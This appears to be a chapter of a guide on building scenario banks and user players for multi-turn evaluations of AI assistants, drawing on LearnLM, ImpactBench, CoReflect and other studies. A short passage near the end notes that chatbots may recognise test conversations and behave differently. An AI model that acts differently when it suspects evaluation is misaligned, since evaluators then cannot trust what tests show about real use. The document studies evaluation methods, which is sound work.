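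Independent drafting is a sensible precaution, since people who write together tend to think of the same cases. The first phase is probably the weak point, because it relied on organisations and not on students. A school can say that it wants a tutor that withholds answers, but students would know more about what they type when an essay is due the next morning.

Players also affected the balance of the evaluation by choosing which scenarios to enact. The 1,180 pairs of conversations averaged about 24 per scenario, but popular scenarios could have many more than dull ones. Averaging results over all pairs therefore gives popular scenarios more weight than the bank's designers intended. An evaluator can avoid this by assigning scenarios to players, or by averaging within each scenario first and then across scenarios.

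### Logs, votes and combinations

Instead of asking organisations which uses to cover, an evaluator could draw them from logs of real conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, sorting them first into OpenAI's fixed categories and separately into clusters that an algorithm formed from the data. The clusters revealed specific uses that the fixed categories had merged into general ones. An evaluator could rewrite a few conversations from each cluster as scenarios, changing any details that might identify the user.

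However, logs are also biased, because people stop asking for things that a system does badly. The logs of a poor AI tutor will contain few of the requests that a good one would attract. New products have no logs to draw on.

Potential users can also vote on which scenarios to include. For *MTalk-Bench*, a benchmark for spoken systems, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) took 20 candidate scenarios from communication research, showed people two at a time, and asked them to pick the more representative or frequent one. They kept the nine highest-ranked scenarios. Voting is easy to run and takes some of the decision away from the designers. But these voters were asked about conversations between people, who may want to discuss different things with a machine. A vote on frequency will also tend to remove rare scenarios.

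Writers can expand a bank much faster by creating personas and situations separately and then combining them. *CoReflect* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an automated evaluation method developed partly at Google DeepMind, paired each of 30 personas with each of 40 situations. A language model checked the 1,200 combinations and rejected implausible ones, such as a young student tutoring a senior engineer, which left 953.

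Such a bank still has only 40 situations, so most of its variety comes from repeating them. The check also changed the balance slightly. Each of the four categories of situations began with 300 combinations, but 273 remained for companionship and similar interaction and only 215 for looking up facts. Li, Feng and colleagues average each model's ratings over all 953 remaining combinations, so companionship unintentionally counts for about 29% of the score and fact-finding for about 23%.

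### A coverage grid

A grid of dimensions shows gaps in coverage, but adding dimensions soon creates more cells than any scenario bank can fill. LearnLM's subjects, settings and goals give 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 combinations. Without medicine, which the team studied separately, there are 56, so the 49 scenarios must leave at least seven empty. Adding two dimensions for learners, keen or reluctant and focused or easily distracted, would raise the 56 to 224.

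A smaller scenario bank might test an assistant that advises tenants. The evaluator lists four problems (deposit, repairs, rent increase, eviction), three goals (learn the rules, get a letter, decide what to do), three kinds of user (confident, distressed, limited English) and two levels of urgency (no deadline, deadline this week). That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations, but the budget allows only 12 scenarios.

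One solution is to cover every pair of values instead of every full combination, as the 12 scenarios below do. Software testers call this pairwise testing.

| Problem | Learn the rules | Get a letter | Decide what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Confident, no deadline | Distressed, deadline | Limited English, no deadline |
| Repairs | Distressed, no deadline | Limited English, deadline | Confident, deadline |
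| Rent increase | Limited English, deadline | Confident, no deadline | Distressed, no deadline |
| Eviction | Confident, deadline | Limited English, no deadline | Distressed, deadline |

The scenarios vary by problem, goal, kind of user and level of urgency. Every option for one of these appears with every option for each of the others in at least one scenario. For example, every problem appears with every goal, and every kind of user appears at both levels of urgency. If a system handles distressed users badly or writes poor letters about repairs, at least one scenario can reveal it.

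The bank can still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine. For example, no scenario has a tenant with limited English who faces eviction this week. The evaluator might add that one by hand, because the tenant could lose their home if the system makes a mistake. If a system does badly on the deposit letter, the grid alone can't show whether the cause was the letter, the distress or the deadline. To find out, the evaluator would need further scenarios that change one thing at a time.

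Scenarios chosen because they separate systems most sharply may be a poor guide to how the systems compare across the full range of uses. *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026) tested ten ways of choosing a small set of items from about 16,000 in benchmarks for audio models. It measured how well each set's scores correlated with the full benchmark's scores for models not used in the selection. With 50 items, choosing those on which models' scores varied most reached a correlation of only 0.72, while random selection balanced across tasks reached 0.86. The best method, which grouped similar items and took one from each group, reached 0.93.

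Most of those items were much simpler than scenarios, and the grouping relied partly on scores from models that had already taken the tests, which an evaluator with a new bank won't have. Still, the result is evidence for spreading a small bank widely rather than concentrating it where systems differ most.

### Weights can reverse a ranking

Once the bank exists, the evaluator has to decide how much each use counts. If $s_k$ is a system's average score on use $k$ and $w_k$ is that use's weight, the overall score is

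$$S = \sum_k w_k s_k, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Even without explicit weights, a plain average across scenarios weights each use by the number of scenarios that happen to cover it.

Suppose a scenario bank covers only practical guidance and writing. System A scores 80 on guidance and 60 on writing, while system B scores 70 on both. They tie at 70 if the two uses have equal weight. A wins if guidance has more weight, and B wins if writing does.

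Usage data can supply the weights, but which system wins depends on the data used. *How People Use ChatGPT* reports a usage mix close to OpenAI's worldwide mix, with practical guidance at 28.8% and writing at 21.5%. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports 14.7% for guidance and 33.2% for writing. The table rescales each pair of figures to add up to 100%.

| Source of the weights | Guidance | Writing | System A | System B |
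|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | 57% | 43% | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | 31% | 69% | 66.2 | 70.0 |

Australians' apparent fondness for writing may reflect who contributed their conversations rather than a difference between countries. The Australian figures come from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs whose contributors Kirk and colleagues describe as a narrow community. An evaluator should check whether the people in the data resemble the people who will use the system.

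OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers personal accounts but leaves out business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses. It also counts messages, while the Australian study counts conversations, so a twenty-message tutoring session counts twenty times in OpenAI's data and once in the Australian study.

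The dates of the sample also affect which uses appear common. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* found that personal use of its Claude assistant rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to nearly 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Weights from a single week in April would overstate how often people ask any assistant about tax.

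Evaluators can also estimate weights from users' ratings. Gan, Held and Yang collected 776 ratings from people who had held ten-minute voice conversations with one of seven models. The full benchmark, which weights every task equally, correlated with those ratings at 0.85. A regression that learned a weight for each item in a small, well-chosen set reached 0.98. Because the regression was fit to only seven models, the correlation may be lower for new ones. The approach also assumes that user satisfaction is the right target, which is doubtful for a tutor if students would rather be given the answers.

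The number of scenarios for each use doesn't have to be proportional to its weight. Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from each demographic group and then adjusted the results to match the census. A scenario bank can likewise hold as many scenarios about evictions as about recipes and adjust for real use in the analysis. It makes sense to publish the score for each use as well, so that readers with different needs can apply their own weights.

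### How a bank can mislead

When scenarios are weighted by frequency, rare uses barely affect the overall score, even if the stakes are high. Suppose one conversation in 500 comes from a tenant whose landlord is changing the locks that evening. A system that gives dangerous advice to every such tenant loses at most 0.2 points out of 100. Giving these cases a larger weight would still require deciding how many good recipes make up for one tenant left homeless. A better solution is to keep them in a separate set with its own minimum standard, and to report failures there regardless of the average.

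Banks also go out of date. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages by June 2025, according to United Nations University, while information seeking rose from 14% to 24%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) found that making and analysing images and other media was the fastest-growing use, at 7.8% of messages. A text-only bank from the year before would miss this use. Individual habits also change. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people began with a few uses and gradually brought more sensitive topics to the chatbot, such as their mental health, so a bank based on new users may underrepresent these topics.

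The list of uses often stays accurate longer than the weights do. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report*, the ten most common tasks' share of traffic on the Claude website fell from 24% in November to 19% in February, yet almost every task in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one. Evaluators could therefore update the weights every few months and the scenarios less often. Even in November, about three quarters of the traffic was outside the top ten, so a scenario bank that covers only the most common tasks will miss most of what people do.

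A published bank of scenarios may end up in the training data of later systems. *LearnLM* prints four of its scenarios in full. One contains a short Python program that miscounts vowels and consonants, along with notes on what is wrong with it. A system trained on that page could repeat the notes without diagnosing the program, which is part of the task. The leak would do less damage than leaked answers to a multiple-choice test, because the tutor still has to respond to a live player.

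Keeping a scenario bank secret protects it from leaks but prevents outsiders from checking whether it is fair. A reasonable compromise is to publish the template and some examples, keep the rest private, and write new scenarios before each major comparison. A system that does much better on the published scenarios than on new ones of similar difficulty was probably trained on them.

CoReflect rewrites its conversation plans after each round to target weaknesses found in that round. This keeps the test difficult, but it means scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable. The plans also move away from ordinary use and towards whatever the tested models did badly.

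A scenario bank may favour its writers' own system, and this is the problem they will find hardest to notice. Google trained LearnLM on conversations that each began with instructions on how the tutor should teach, and on raters' judgements of how closely its replies followed such instructions. Every scenario in Google's bank also gives the tutor teaching instructions, and the team reviewed draft scenarios for relevance to its own principles of good teaching. The bank therefore concentrates on the tutor's ability to follow teaching instructions, which the training was meant to improve.

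The team had a good reason for this, because companies and schools had told it that following such instructions was the most immediately useful thing an AI tutor could do. Every system in the comparison also received the same instructions. But many students ask a general assistant for help without any instructions from a teacher, and the template doesn't cover this use. The judges' preference for LearnLM is therefore good evidence about tutors that follow a teacher's written instructions, but weaker evidence about tutoring in general.

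To measure this bias, an evaluator can have someone with no stake in the result build a second bank from the same list of uses. If the developer's system leads by ten points on the developer's bank and by four on the outsider's, the choice of scenarios probably accounts for much of the difference. A separate study is a rougher check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all six of CoReflect's criteria, which might look suspicious given where some of the work took place. Petrova and colleagues, who work for the research recruitment company Prolific, also ranked it first, against different rivals and on topics that participants chose themselves. CoReflect's bank may still have inflated Gemini's lead, but it probably didn't create it.

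## Writing a scenario

A scenario writer has to tell players who they are and what they want without dictating what they say. The template in *LearnLM* has nine key properties. The writer chooses three from fixed lists and composes the other six, in the order shown below.

| Property | What it holds constant | What it leaves free | Equivalent outside teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Subject area (chosen) | The academic field | The topic within it | The type of service, such as broadband |
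| 2. Subtopic (composed) | The topic, such as algebra | How deep the conversation goes | The type of problem, such as a disputed bill |
| 3. Setting (chosen) | Whether a teacher runs the course or the learner studies alone | The learner's other circumstances | Where the user meets the system and whose rules apply |
| 4. Learning goal (chosen) | The kind of help the learner wants | How much help is enough | The user's goal, such as a refund |
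| 5. Grounding material (composed) | The essay, video or problem under discussion, if any | Which parts of it come up | A bill, contract or photograph |
| 6. Persona (composed) | Three to six traits, motives and habits | The player's wording | The same |
| 7. Opening message (composed) | The user's first message, word for word | Every later message | The same |
| 8. Conversation plan (composed) | The user's background and the actions to bring in | When and how the player brings them in | The same |
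| 9. System instructions (composed) | What the deployer wants the system to do | How the system does it | The company's policies |

The subject area and subtopic mainly help evaluators check coverage. They add little to the conversation itself, because the opening message and the plan already convey the topic. The setting matters more, because it can change what counts as a good reply. In a classroom, the tutor should follow the teacher's instructions even if the student wants something else. With someone studying alone, the tutor has some leeway to put the learner's wishes ahead of its instructions. Giving an answer on request could therefore be a failure in a classroom but acceptable when someone is studying alone.

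The study software sent both systems the same opening message on the player's behalf, with the same materials and instructions. The first replies can therefore be compared as directly as answers to a single question. The player chose what to say from the second message on. Scenario writers tend to put too much into the opening message. *MemoryForge* (2026), a study of simulated users, describes a real person who asked for a party invitation and gave the occasion, place and time, but nothing about tone or structure. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), real users revealed 56% of what they wanted in their first message, and language models prompted to act as users revealed much more.

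It helps to write the opening before the plan, because the writer can then see which facts the opening leaves out and include them in the plan in case a system asks for them.

Personas can be reused across scenarios, which lets an evaluator see whether a system handles the same kind of user badly in several subjects. For example, the six traits of the student in the Python scenario below also appear, word for word, in a medical scenario about platelets. Traits can be hard to act, though, because a player told to be "impatient" has to guess how to show it. A rule such as "gives the date only when asked" is clearer. *ARGUS* (2026), a framework for user simulators, separates adjectives describing the user from rules about how the user speaks and what the user shares.

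### The Python student

In the Python scenario, a student on an introductory course has written a program to count the vowels, consonants, capitals and lower-case letters in a piece of text. It runs without errors, but the counts look wrong for the sentence "Am I a better coder than Steve Jobs?" The program finds 9 vowels and 27 consonants, but there are 11 and 17. It checks only for lower-case vowels and counts every other character as a consonant, including the capital A and I, the seven spaces and the question mark.

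The student opens with "Why doesn't this work?" and pastes in the code. The test sentence is only in the plan, so a tutor that starts diagnosing immediately may never see it, though it will if it asks what the student typed.

The persona is a student who gives minimal answers, asks no questions, shows no work and wants a solution. But in the system instructions, the teacher tells the tutor to be brief and encouraging, and to guide the student without giving away the answer or the code.

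The tutor therefore has to lead the debugging. If it asks what the student thinks is wrong, the student will probably say "no idea". If it suggests running the program on "A!", even this student can report the result, no vowels and two consonants, which exposes both bugs. Posting corrected code will satisfy the student but break the teacher's rule.

The scenario can also reveal when a tutor is too strict. The LearnLM team analysed a sample of players' comments from across the bank. Players who preferred LearnLM mentioned how readily a tutor gave away answers in 34% of their comments, compared with 19% for players who preferred the other system. Some praised LearnLM for making them work, but one complained that it held back answers when the student clearly needed them.

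### The Hamlet student

In the Hamlet scenario, the difficulty comes from the student's behaviour rather than the task. A high-school student has a class discussion tomorrow about Yorick's skull, found the play dry, and opens by asking for a quick explanation. In the persona, the student keeps raising unrelated questions, steers towards non-academic topics and argues with the tutor. The scenario has no grounding material, and its plan contains background but no specific actions. The tutor's instructions are to plan the session, guide the student through it, and finish once the student has shown understanding.

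The scenario can show whether a tutor brings the student back to the play, and whether it does so without lecturing. But it lets the player choose the digressions. A player who mentions football to one tutor and tells the other that school is pointless has given the second a harder job. Naming two digressions in the plan would make the two conversations more comparable.

The instruction to finish also conflicts with the study's requirement of at least ten turns, five from each side. If the student shows understanding after six turns and the tutor correctly wraps up, the player still has to keep talking.

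### A billing dispute

Suppose a broadband company wants to compare two assistants for its website, and the uses it has decided to cover include disputed bills. The scenario below draws on *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (2026), a customer-service test that gives each simulated customer a persona, a reason for getting in touch and a list of what they know.

| Property | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject area | Broadband and television |
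| Subtopic | Charges for a cancelled TV package |
| Setting | Chat on the company's website, with the customer logged in |
| Goal | Get a refund |
| Grounding material | Bills for April, May and June, each with an £18 TV charge. Both the customer and the system can see them. |
| Persona | Writes short messages. Gives facts when asked, but not before. Gets annoyed if the system asks for the same thing twice. Accepts a clear explanation. |
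| Opening message | "you're still charging me for tv i cancelled" |
| Plan: facts | You cancelled by phone on 20 March. Your reference is C4471. Nobody mentioned a notice period. You have paid £54 since then and want all of it back. |
| Plan: actions | If the system offers less than £54, ask why. Find out whether July's bill will include the charge. Leave when you know what you will get and when, or when you see no point in going on. |
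| System instructions | Help customers with their bills. A cancelled package ends on the last day of the month after cancellation. Refund any later charges once the customer has given the date and reference. Refunds take five working days. |

The customer is partly wrong. The package ended on 30 April, so April's charge stands and the correct refund is £36. A system can fail by refunding £54, by refusing to refund anything, or by offering £36 without a reason the customer can follow. It can also fail earlier, by promising a refund before asking for the reference.

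The last line of the persona matters because it lets the system affect the outcome. If the player had to stay angry whatever happened, a clear explanation would make no difference.

### How tightly to script

The company could give players much less than this, or much more. The table shows three versions of the same dispute.

| | Bare goal | Goal with a plan | Objectives pinned to turns |
|---|---|---|---|
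| What the player receives | You are still paying for a TV package you cancelled. Get your money back. | The scenario above | The same facts, with a schedule: give the date and reference in message 2, insist on £54 in message 3, threaten to leave in message 4 |
| What can still vary | The facts, the order of events and the wording | The order of events and the wording | The wording |
| Main risk | The player invents a different cancellation date for each system, which changes the correct refund | An action comes up with one system but not the other | An objective no longer fits the conversation |

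A goal alone is enough when the evaluator mainly wants to see what a system does unprompted. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured how often chatbots act like people, for instance by claiming to have feelings. They gave a user simulator a situation (such as planning a trip), one of 960 opening messages, and general advice on style. The simulator had no plan and continued until each side had sent five messages. A plan would have added little, because no particular fact or event had to come up.

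*BayesBench* (2026) has a simulated user tell a chatbot about a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The simulated user receives the whole story at the start and, before each message, a reminder of which part to tell next. This method suits a study of how a system's opinion changes as evidence accumulates, because every system has to receive the evidence in the same order.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots support or undermine users' wellbeing in conversations of up to six turns, where a turn is a user's message and the reply. Each scenario has a persona, a goal, a hidden aim of drawing out a failure, and a list of *anchors*, which fix the important moments. An anchor is a pair $(t, o)$, meaning that the simulated user should pursue objective $o$ at turn $t$. Anchors don't specify the user's wording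 or assume a particular reply. Before each message, the simulator plans how to answer the system's last reply while moving towards the next anchor.

In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and wants the chatbot to choose. The scenario tests whether the chatbot still invites the learner to weigh the options. An anchor at the third turn could have the learner stress that enrolment closes soon. If the chatbot has just asked about the learner's interests, the simulated learner might answer briefly and then mention the deadline. If the chatbot has already picked a course, the simulated learner might ask whether to enrol straight away.

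Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested the effect of anchors on 48 scenarios with three chatbots, running each conversation three times. A language model checked which of the scenario's objectives came up. Repeats of the same conversation differed on this 6.1% of the time with anchors and 18.9% without them. Anchors therefore make conversations more alike, but these figures don't establish that anchors make comparisons between systems more accurate, because they measure what the user brought up and not how consistent the verdicts were.

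Anchors also tend to make users pushy. Experts who reviewed 86 of the conversations rated the pressure on the chatbot as significant or extreme in 71% of them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues therefore warn against using ImpactBench's failure rates to estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

De Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020) point out in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* that a tight script can also remove things that real users do. One of their examples is MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which people followed scripts to book hotels, restaurants and trains. If the first booking failed, the script supplied an alternative that would work, so no search for a hotel took more than two attempts. People also finished each booking before starting the next, and couldn't change their restaurant after seeing the train times. A system could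 therefore do well on these conversations without being tested on customers who change their minds.

For comparing two systems, a goal with a plan is usually the best starting point. In the billing dispute, scripting the reference number into the second message would hide an important difference between the systems, because the player would supply it whether or not the system asked. If one event is essential to the test, the writer can tie it to a condition instead of a turn. For example, the customer asks why if the system offers less than £54, in whichever turn that happens. If a system never makes an offer, the customer never asks, which is also useful information about that system.

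### Faults and their symptoms

Players often copy the wording of a scenario, as callers did in the DARPA trials when they read dates aloud from a table. De Vries and colleagues found the same habit in MultiWOZ. One script described a restaurant that should serve Chinese food and be in the south, and the user wrote, "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese." The researchers suggest that "Chinese restaurant" would be more usual. They give examples rather than counts, but *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016) measured the effect. People described restaurants from either text or pictures, and raters found the descriptions from pictures more natural on average, scoring them 4.43 compared with 4.09.

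Copying the scenario's wording can distort a comparison even in a matched pair, where both systems receive the copied text. Scenario writers tend to write complete, orderly sentences, which are easier to answer than what users normally type. If system A is better than B at handling vague requests, copied text will hide the difference.

Pictures are a partial remedy. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that text written from pictures was less similar to the underlying facts, but notes that pictures can express only limited complexity. A notice period, for example, would be hard to draw. *Natural Notation for the Domestic Internet of Things* (2015) describes a compromise, in which sheets showed a household problem mostly in images, with as few words as possible. In a scenario about a bill, the player could see the bill and a few bare facts,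 such as "20 March, phone, C4471". Sample phrases are best avoided. The platelets scenario offers three, including "I don't understand", and players could easily repeat them in many of its conversations.

That scenario's plan also contradicts its persona. The student "does not pose questions", yet the plan is to ask the tutor for help with three learning objectives. As a result, players resolve the conflict differently. One asks about all three objectives and another waits in silence, or the same player asks with the first system and waits with the second. The writer can remove the contradiction by saying which questions are exceptions, or by putting the objectives in the opening message.

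A plan can also decide in advance something that the system should influence. In a medical scenario about jaundice in newborns, the student has to get a quiz question wrong and later work through a clinical case successfully. The mistake is useful because it gives both tutors something to correct. But requiring success means that the student solves the case even after a confusing explanation.

Players invent facts that the scenario leaves out. If the billing scenario had no cancellation date, one player might say March and another May, and the correct refund would differ. *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) limits simulated customers to a written memory and has them say they are "not sure" about anything else. It also bars them from confirming a fact just because the system has stated it. Otherwise, if the system asked a leading question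 such as "You cancelled in April, didn't you?", an agreeable player might say yes and spoil the comparison. The first rule can make customers unrealistic, for example by leaving them unsure of their own postcode, so the writer should supply the facts that any real customer would know.

If a system can achieve the goal in its first reply, players run out of things to say. Their conversations are then very short or, where there is a minimum length, padded with thanks and filler questions. This would happen in the billing dispute if the opening message included the date, the reference and the three charges. To avoid this, the writer can move some facts into the plan or give the user a second request. In *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, eight of the eighteen tasks include requests that customers must raise themselves, such as asking how many T-shirt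 options a shop has. But if real users would leave after one reply, a single-turn test is more suitable than a stretched conversation.

Finally, a scenario may reveal to the player which behaviour the evaluator wants to test. The Python plan names the missing capital vowels and has the player see whether the tutor helps them notice the punctuation problem. The player must therefore pretend not to understand a fault while waiting for the tutor to explain it, and may drop hints or judge the tutor mainly on that point. Another LearnLM scenario, about polynomials, has a nervous student whose first language isn't English. The player is meant to see whether the tutor notices the nerves and simplifies its English. But the opening message is a neatly set out maths problem that shows neither trait, so the tutor can't notice them unless the player shows them later. Plans would work better if they gave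 the player actions, such as "use simple English and apologise when you make a mistake", and left the "see if" lines for separate notes to the judges.

Such hints can change what people ask. De Vries and colleagues describe a large collection of questions about images, created partly to help people with impaired vision. The researchers who built it told workers to write questions that would stump a "smart robot". When a later project collected questions from blind people, these were more conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture.

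The system can also detect hints in a scenario. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues couldn't rule out that some chatbots recognised ImpactBench conversations as tests and behaved differently. A customer who mentions exactly the right policy when it's needed may seem staged to a model as well as to a person. If an evaluator wants to know whether a tutor gives away answers by default, the system instructions also can't include a line forbidding it.

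### Testing the scenario before using it

Writers are poor judges of their own scenarios because they already know what they meant. Even a careful process produces some weak scenarios. A language model wrote the ImpactBench scenarios. Ten experts rated a sample of them for realism and usefulness, and about a quarter of the 87 ratings were "poor" or "weak".

A pilot can be small. *Understanding Gesture and Speech Multimodal Interactions for Manipulation Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020) describes two pilots with six people each. In one, participants read a command such as "move right" and said what they would tell the system to do. They commonly repeated the command. In the other, participants saw an animation of the movement instead. The researchers dropped the written commands from the main study.

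Someone who didn't write the billing dispute scenario should first read it and list the questions they couldn't answer as the customer. Four or five people can then play the customer with both systems. The evaluator searches their messages for phrases copied from the scenario and marks every fact they invented. The evaluator can also note where each planned action came up and whether any conversation ended after one reply.

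When several players go wrong in the same place, the text is probably the cause. If only one does, the problem may be the player, which calls for a different check. The same applies to user simulators. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) lists typical errors, including skipping steps, stopping before finishing every task and retrying after a booking has already succeeded. If two different models both stop before asking about July's bill, the plan probably doesn't make clear that the question is required.

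The evaluator should also ask players what they found awkward. *Collecting and Characterizing Natural Language Utterances for Specifying Data Visualizations* (2021) asked pilot participants for two or more natural ways to request a chart. Some said they struggled to think of a second, so they paraphrased the first. Others thought the two requests together had to describe the chart. The researchers changed the wording to "one or more". The transcripts alone might not have shown why the second requests sounded contrived. Asking players what they thought the scenario was testing can also show whether it gives too much away.

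A deliberately faulty system is a useful addition to the pilot. For the billing dispute, the evaluator could change one assistant's instructions so that it refunds whatever the customer claims. If judges reading the transcripts can't tell it from the normal version, either the customer isn't pressing for the full £54 or the judges don't know what to look for.

After revising the text, the evaluator needs new players for the second pilot, because the first group already knows about the notice period. The wording should then stay fixed for the whole comparison, and the pilot conversations should stay out of the results. If the evaluator finds a fault halfway through, the safest course is to correct it and collect that scenario's pairs again, since conversations before and after the change come from different tests.

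## Choosing who plays the user

The choice of who plays the user can change the result even when the scenario and the system stay the same. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people to act as customers of an online shop whose assistant ran on GPT-4o. Both groups drew on the same 18 tasks, but the assistant completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

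Five kinds of player are available. The table compares them, with crowdworkers meaning people who do small paid tasks online.

| Player | Cost | Control | What they can judge | What they get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the target group | High, mostly for recruitment | Low to moderate | Whether they understood the system and found it useful | Drift from the scenario into their own circumstances |
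| Domain expert | High, mostly for pay | High after training | Whether the system was correct | Know too much to be confused |
| Trained actor | High, because rehearsal takes time | High for a few roles | How the system treated the character | May overplay emotion, and can't improvise technical detail |
| Crowdworker | Moderate | Moderate after screening | Whether the system was easy to use | Rush, or copy the scenario |
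| User simulator | Very low | High for facts, lower for manner | Little that a judge couldn't get from the transcript | Cooperate too readily, write too well and disclose too much |

### Human players

Members of the target group don't have to imagine what such a user would ask, as anyone else would. A teenager who is reading Hamlet can ask their own questions and say whether an explanation made sense to them. Finding enough of these people is difficult. Seshadri and colleagues wanted about 40 people for each combination of group and age, but found only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 or over. Their recruitment platform had limited availability in Nigeria, so they relied on participants there to invite others.

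They also removed cues about identity and behaviour from the task instructions, which makes sense when the players belong to the target group. If an evaluator recruits impatient customers and gives them a persona that explains how to be impatient, they may act out the description instead of behaving as they normally would. For such players, the scenario can provide just the goal and the facts, without a persona.

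Experts are easier to direct. The players in *LearnLM* had advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors, so they could recognize a tutor's mistakes and had seen the ones students make. But an expert may not ask the questions a beginner would. Suppose a tutor tells the Python student to check whether the program is case-sensitive. A beginner might ask what that means, or change the wrong line. The expert understands the hint immediately and has to decide how long to pretend otherwise. If the expert stops pretending too soon, a tutor that relies on jargon will look as good as one that explains it. *LearnLM* itself calls role-playing experts "imperfect proxies for students".

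Actors can play a character consistently over many performances, which is why medical schools train people to play patients. They are probably most useful for testing voice assistants, which have to handle shaky or irritated voices. In a text chat, much of their skill goes unused. Actors also need to rehearse, which makes them impractical for testing 50 scenarios that each need only a few conversations.

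Crowdworkers are cheaper and far more numerous. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 of them $20 an hour to get help with maths or with writing a document from one of nine language models. The 909 conversations lasted more than 20 minutes on average and cost $5.33 each for maths and $6.50 for documents. The total was about $10,000, or $11 per conversation, and the extra presumably went on fees and rejected work.

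Dou and colleagues found that random problems led to shallow conversations, so they let workers choose a maths problem or a document topic. Workers who chose a document also answered at least six questions about its content before the chat. This reduced the researchers' control but meant that workers had something to say. Even so, when two workers discussed the same maths problem with the same model, their ratings differed by more than one point out of ten in 55.9% of cases, so a single worker's opinion of a system is weak evidence.

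### Training and adherence checks

LearnLM's players had to pass a quiz before starting. A good quiz covers the mistakes that players make. Players might have to say what they would do if the system requested a fact that the scenario doesn't contain, or pick which of three messages copies the scenario's wording. Screening can also test attention. Ji and colleagues excluded workers who couldn't tell a sabotaged chatbot from the others.

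After the conversations, someone has to check that the players followed the scenario. LearnLM's judges rated this on a seven-point scale before assessing the tutor. In 93.2% of transcripts, the judges' average rating indicated that the player had followed the scenario.

That leaves about 160 of the 2,360 conversations in which the player departed from the scenario. If each belonged to a different matched pair, 13.6% of pairs would be affected. If the departures always occurred in both conversations of a pair, 6.8% would be. A player who strays in the same way with both systems distorts the comparison less than one who strays with only one, so it would help to ask judges whether the player seemed to be the same student in both conversations.

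A language model can do some of this checking. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers, then used GPT-5 to score their role-play and how carefully they answered a survey afterwards. The researchers kept conversations that scored at least 80 out of 100. One of them also labelled 51 conversations by hand. The model had rejected nine of the 11 labelled bad, but also six of the 40 labelled good. A filter like this might discard some realistic behaviour, because a customer who types three words and gets annoyed can look like a careless participant.

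An adherence score measures only how closely the player matched the text, so even a perfect score doesn't establish that any real user would behave like that. For example, an expert playing the Python student could type "no idea" four times and then produce a flawless diagnosis without breaking any line of the persona. LearnLM's judges were also teaching experts, so they probably shared the players' idea of what a student is like.

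The same limit applies to user simulators. For *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), researchers read 2,345 simulated messages by hand and found that 98.6% of those meant to convey part of the task did so. The simulated users followed their instructions very well, but a person might have conveyed the same information later, in fragments, or not at all.

### How a user simulator works

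Most recent multi-turn evaluations use simulators, in large part because they cost less than human players. The best simulators in SimulatorArena cost nine or ten cents per conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran 48,540 simulated conversations for ImpactBench. Using human players at $5.33 per conversation would have cost about $259,000.

In the simplest design, the evaluator gives a language model a prompt with a persona, a goal and a stopping rule. For the broadband dispute, it might read:

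> You are a customer of a broadband company. You cancelled your TV package by phone on 20 March, and your reference is C4471. You have since paid £54 for it and want the money back. Write one short message at a time. Give the date and the reference only when asked. If the company offers less than £54, ask why. Write END when you know what you will get and when, or when you see no point in going on.

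The software sends the model this prompt and the conversation so far, passes its message to the system, and repeats the process after each reply. In the notation used earlier, the simulator draws the next message from

$$q_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid I, S, h_t, r_t),$$

where $I$ is what the user knows and wants and $S$ is how the user writes and behaves. The question of fidelity is how closely $\pi$ resembles $P$, the distribution of real users' messages.

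The stopping rule needs care because a language model has no outside reason to end a conversation and tends to keep talking. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, GPT-5.6 Sol ended only 49.8% of its conversations when prompted to act as the user, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended 21.8%. Evaluators therefore usually add a length limit.

*Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more elaborate rule for ending a conversation. The software splits a driver's request into separate targets and tracks which ones the assistant has completed. The conversation ends when no target remains open and the driver has used at least half of the eight to ten exchanges allowed. The drawback is that if an assistant finishes sooner, the driver keeps talking until that minimum is reached.

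A second model can check each message before it reaches the system. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) did this in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, a study of Replika, an app that acts as a friend or romantic partner. They tested how it responded to vulnerable or high-risk users, including people with depression, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress. Three language models drafted descriptions of such users, and a clinical psychologist chose the most suitable, which gave nine personas.

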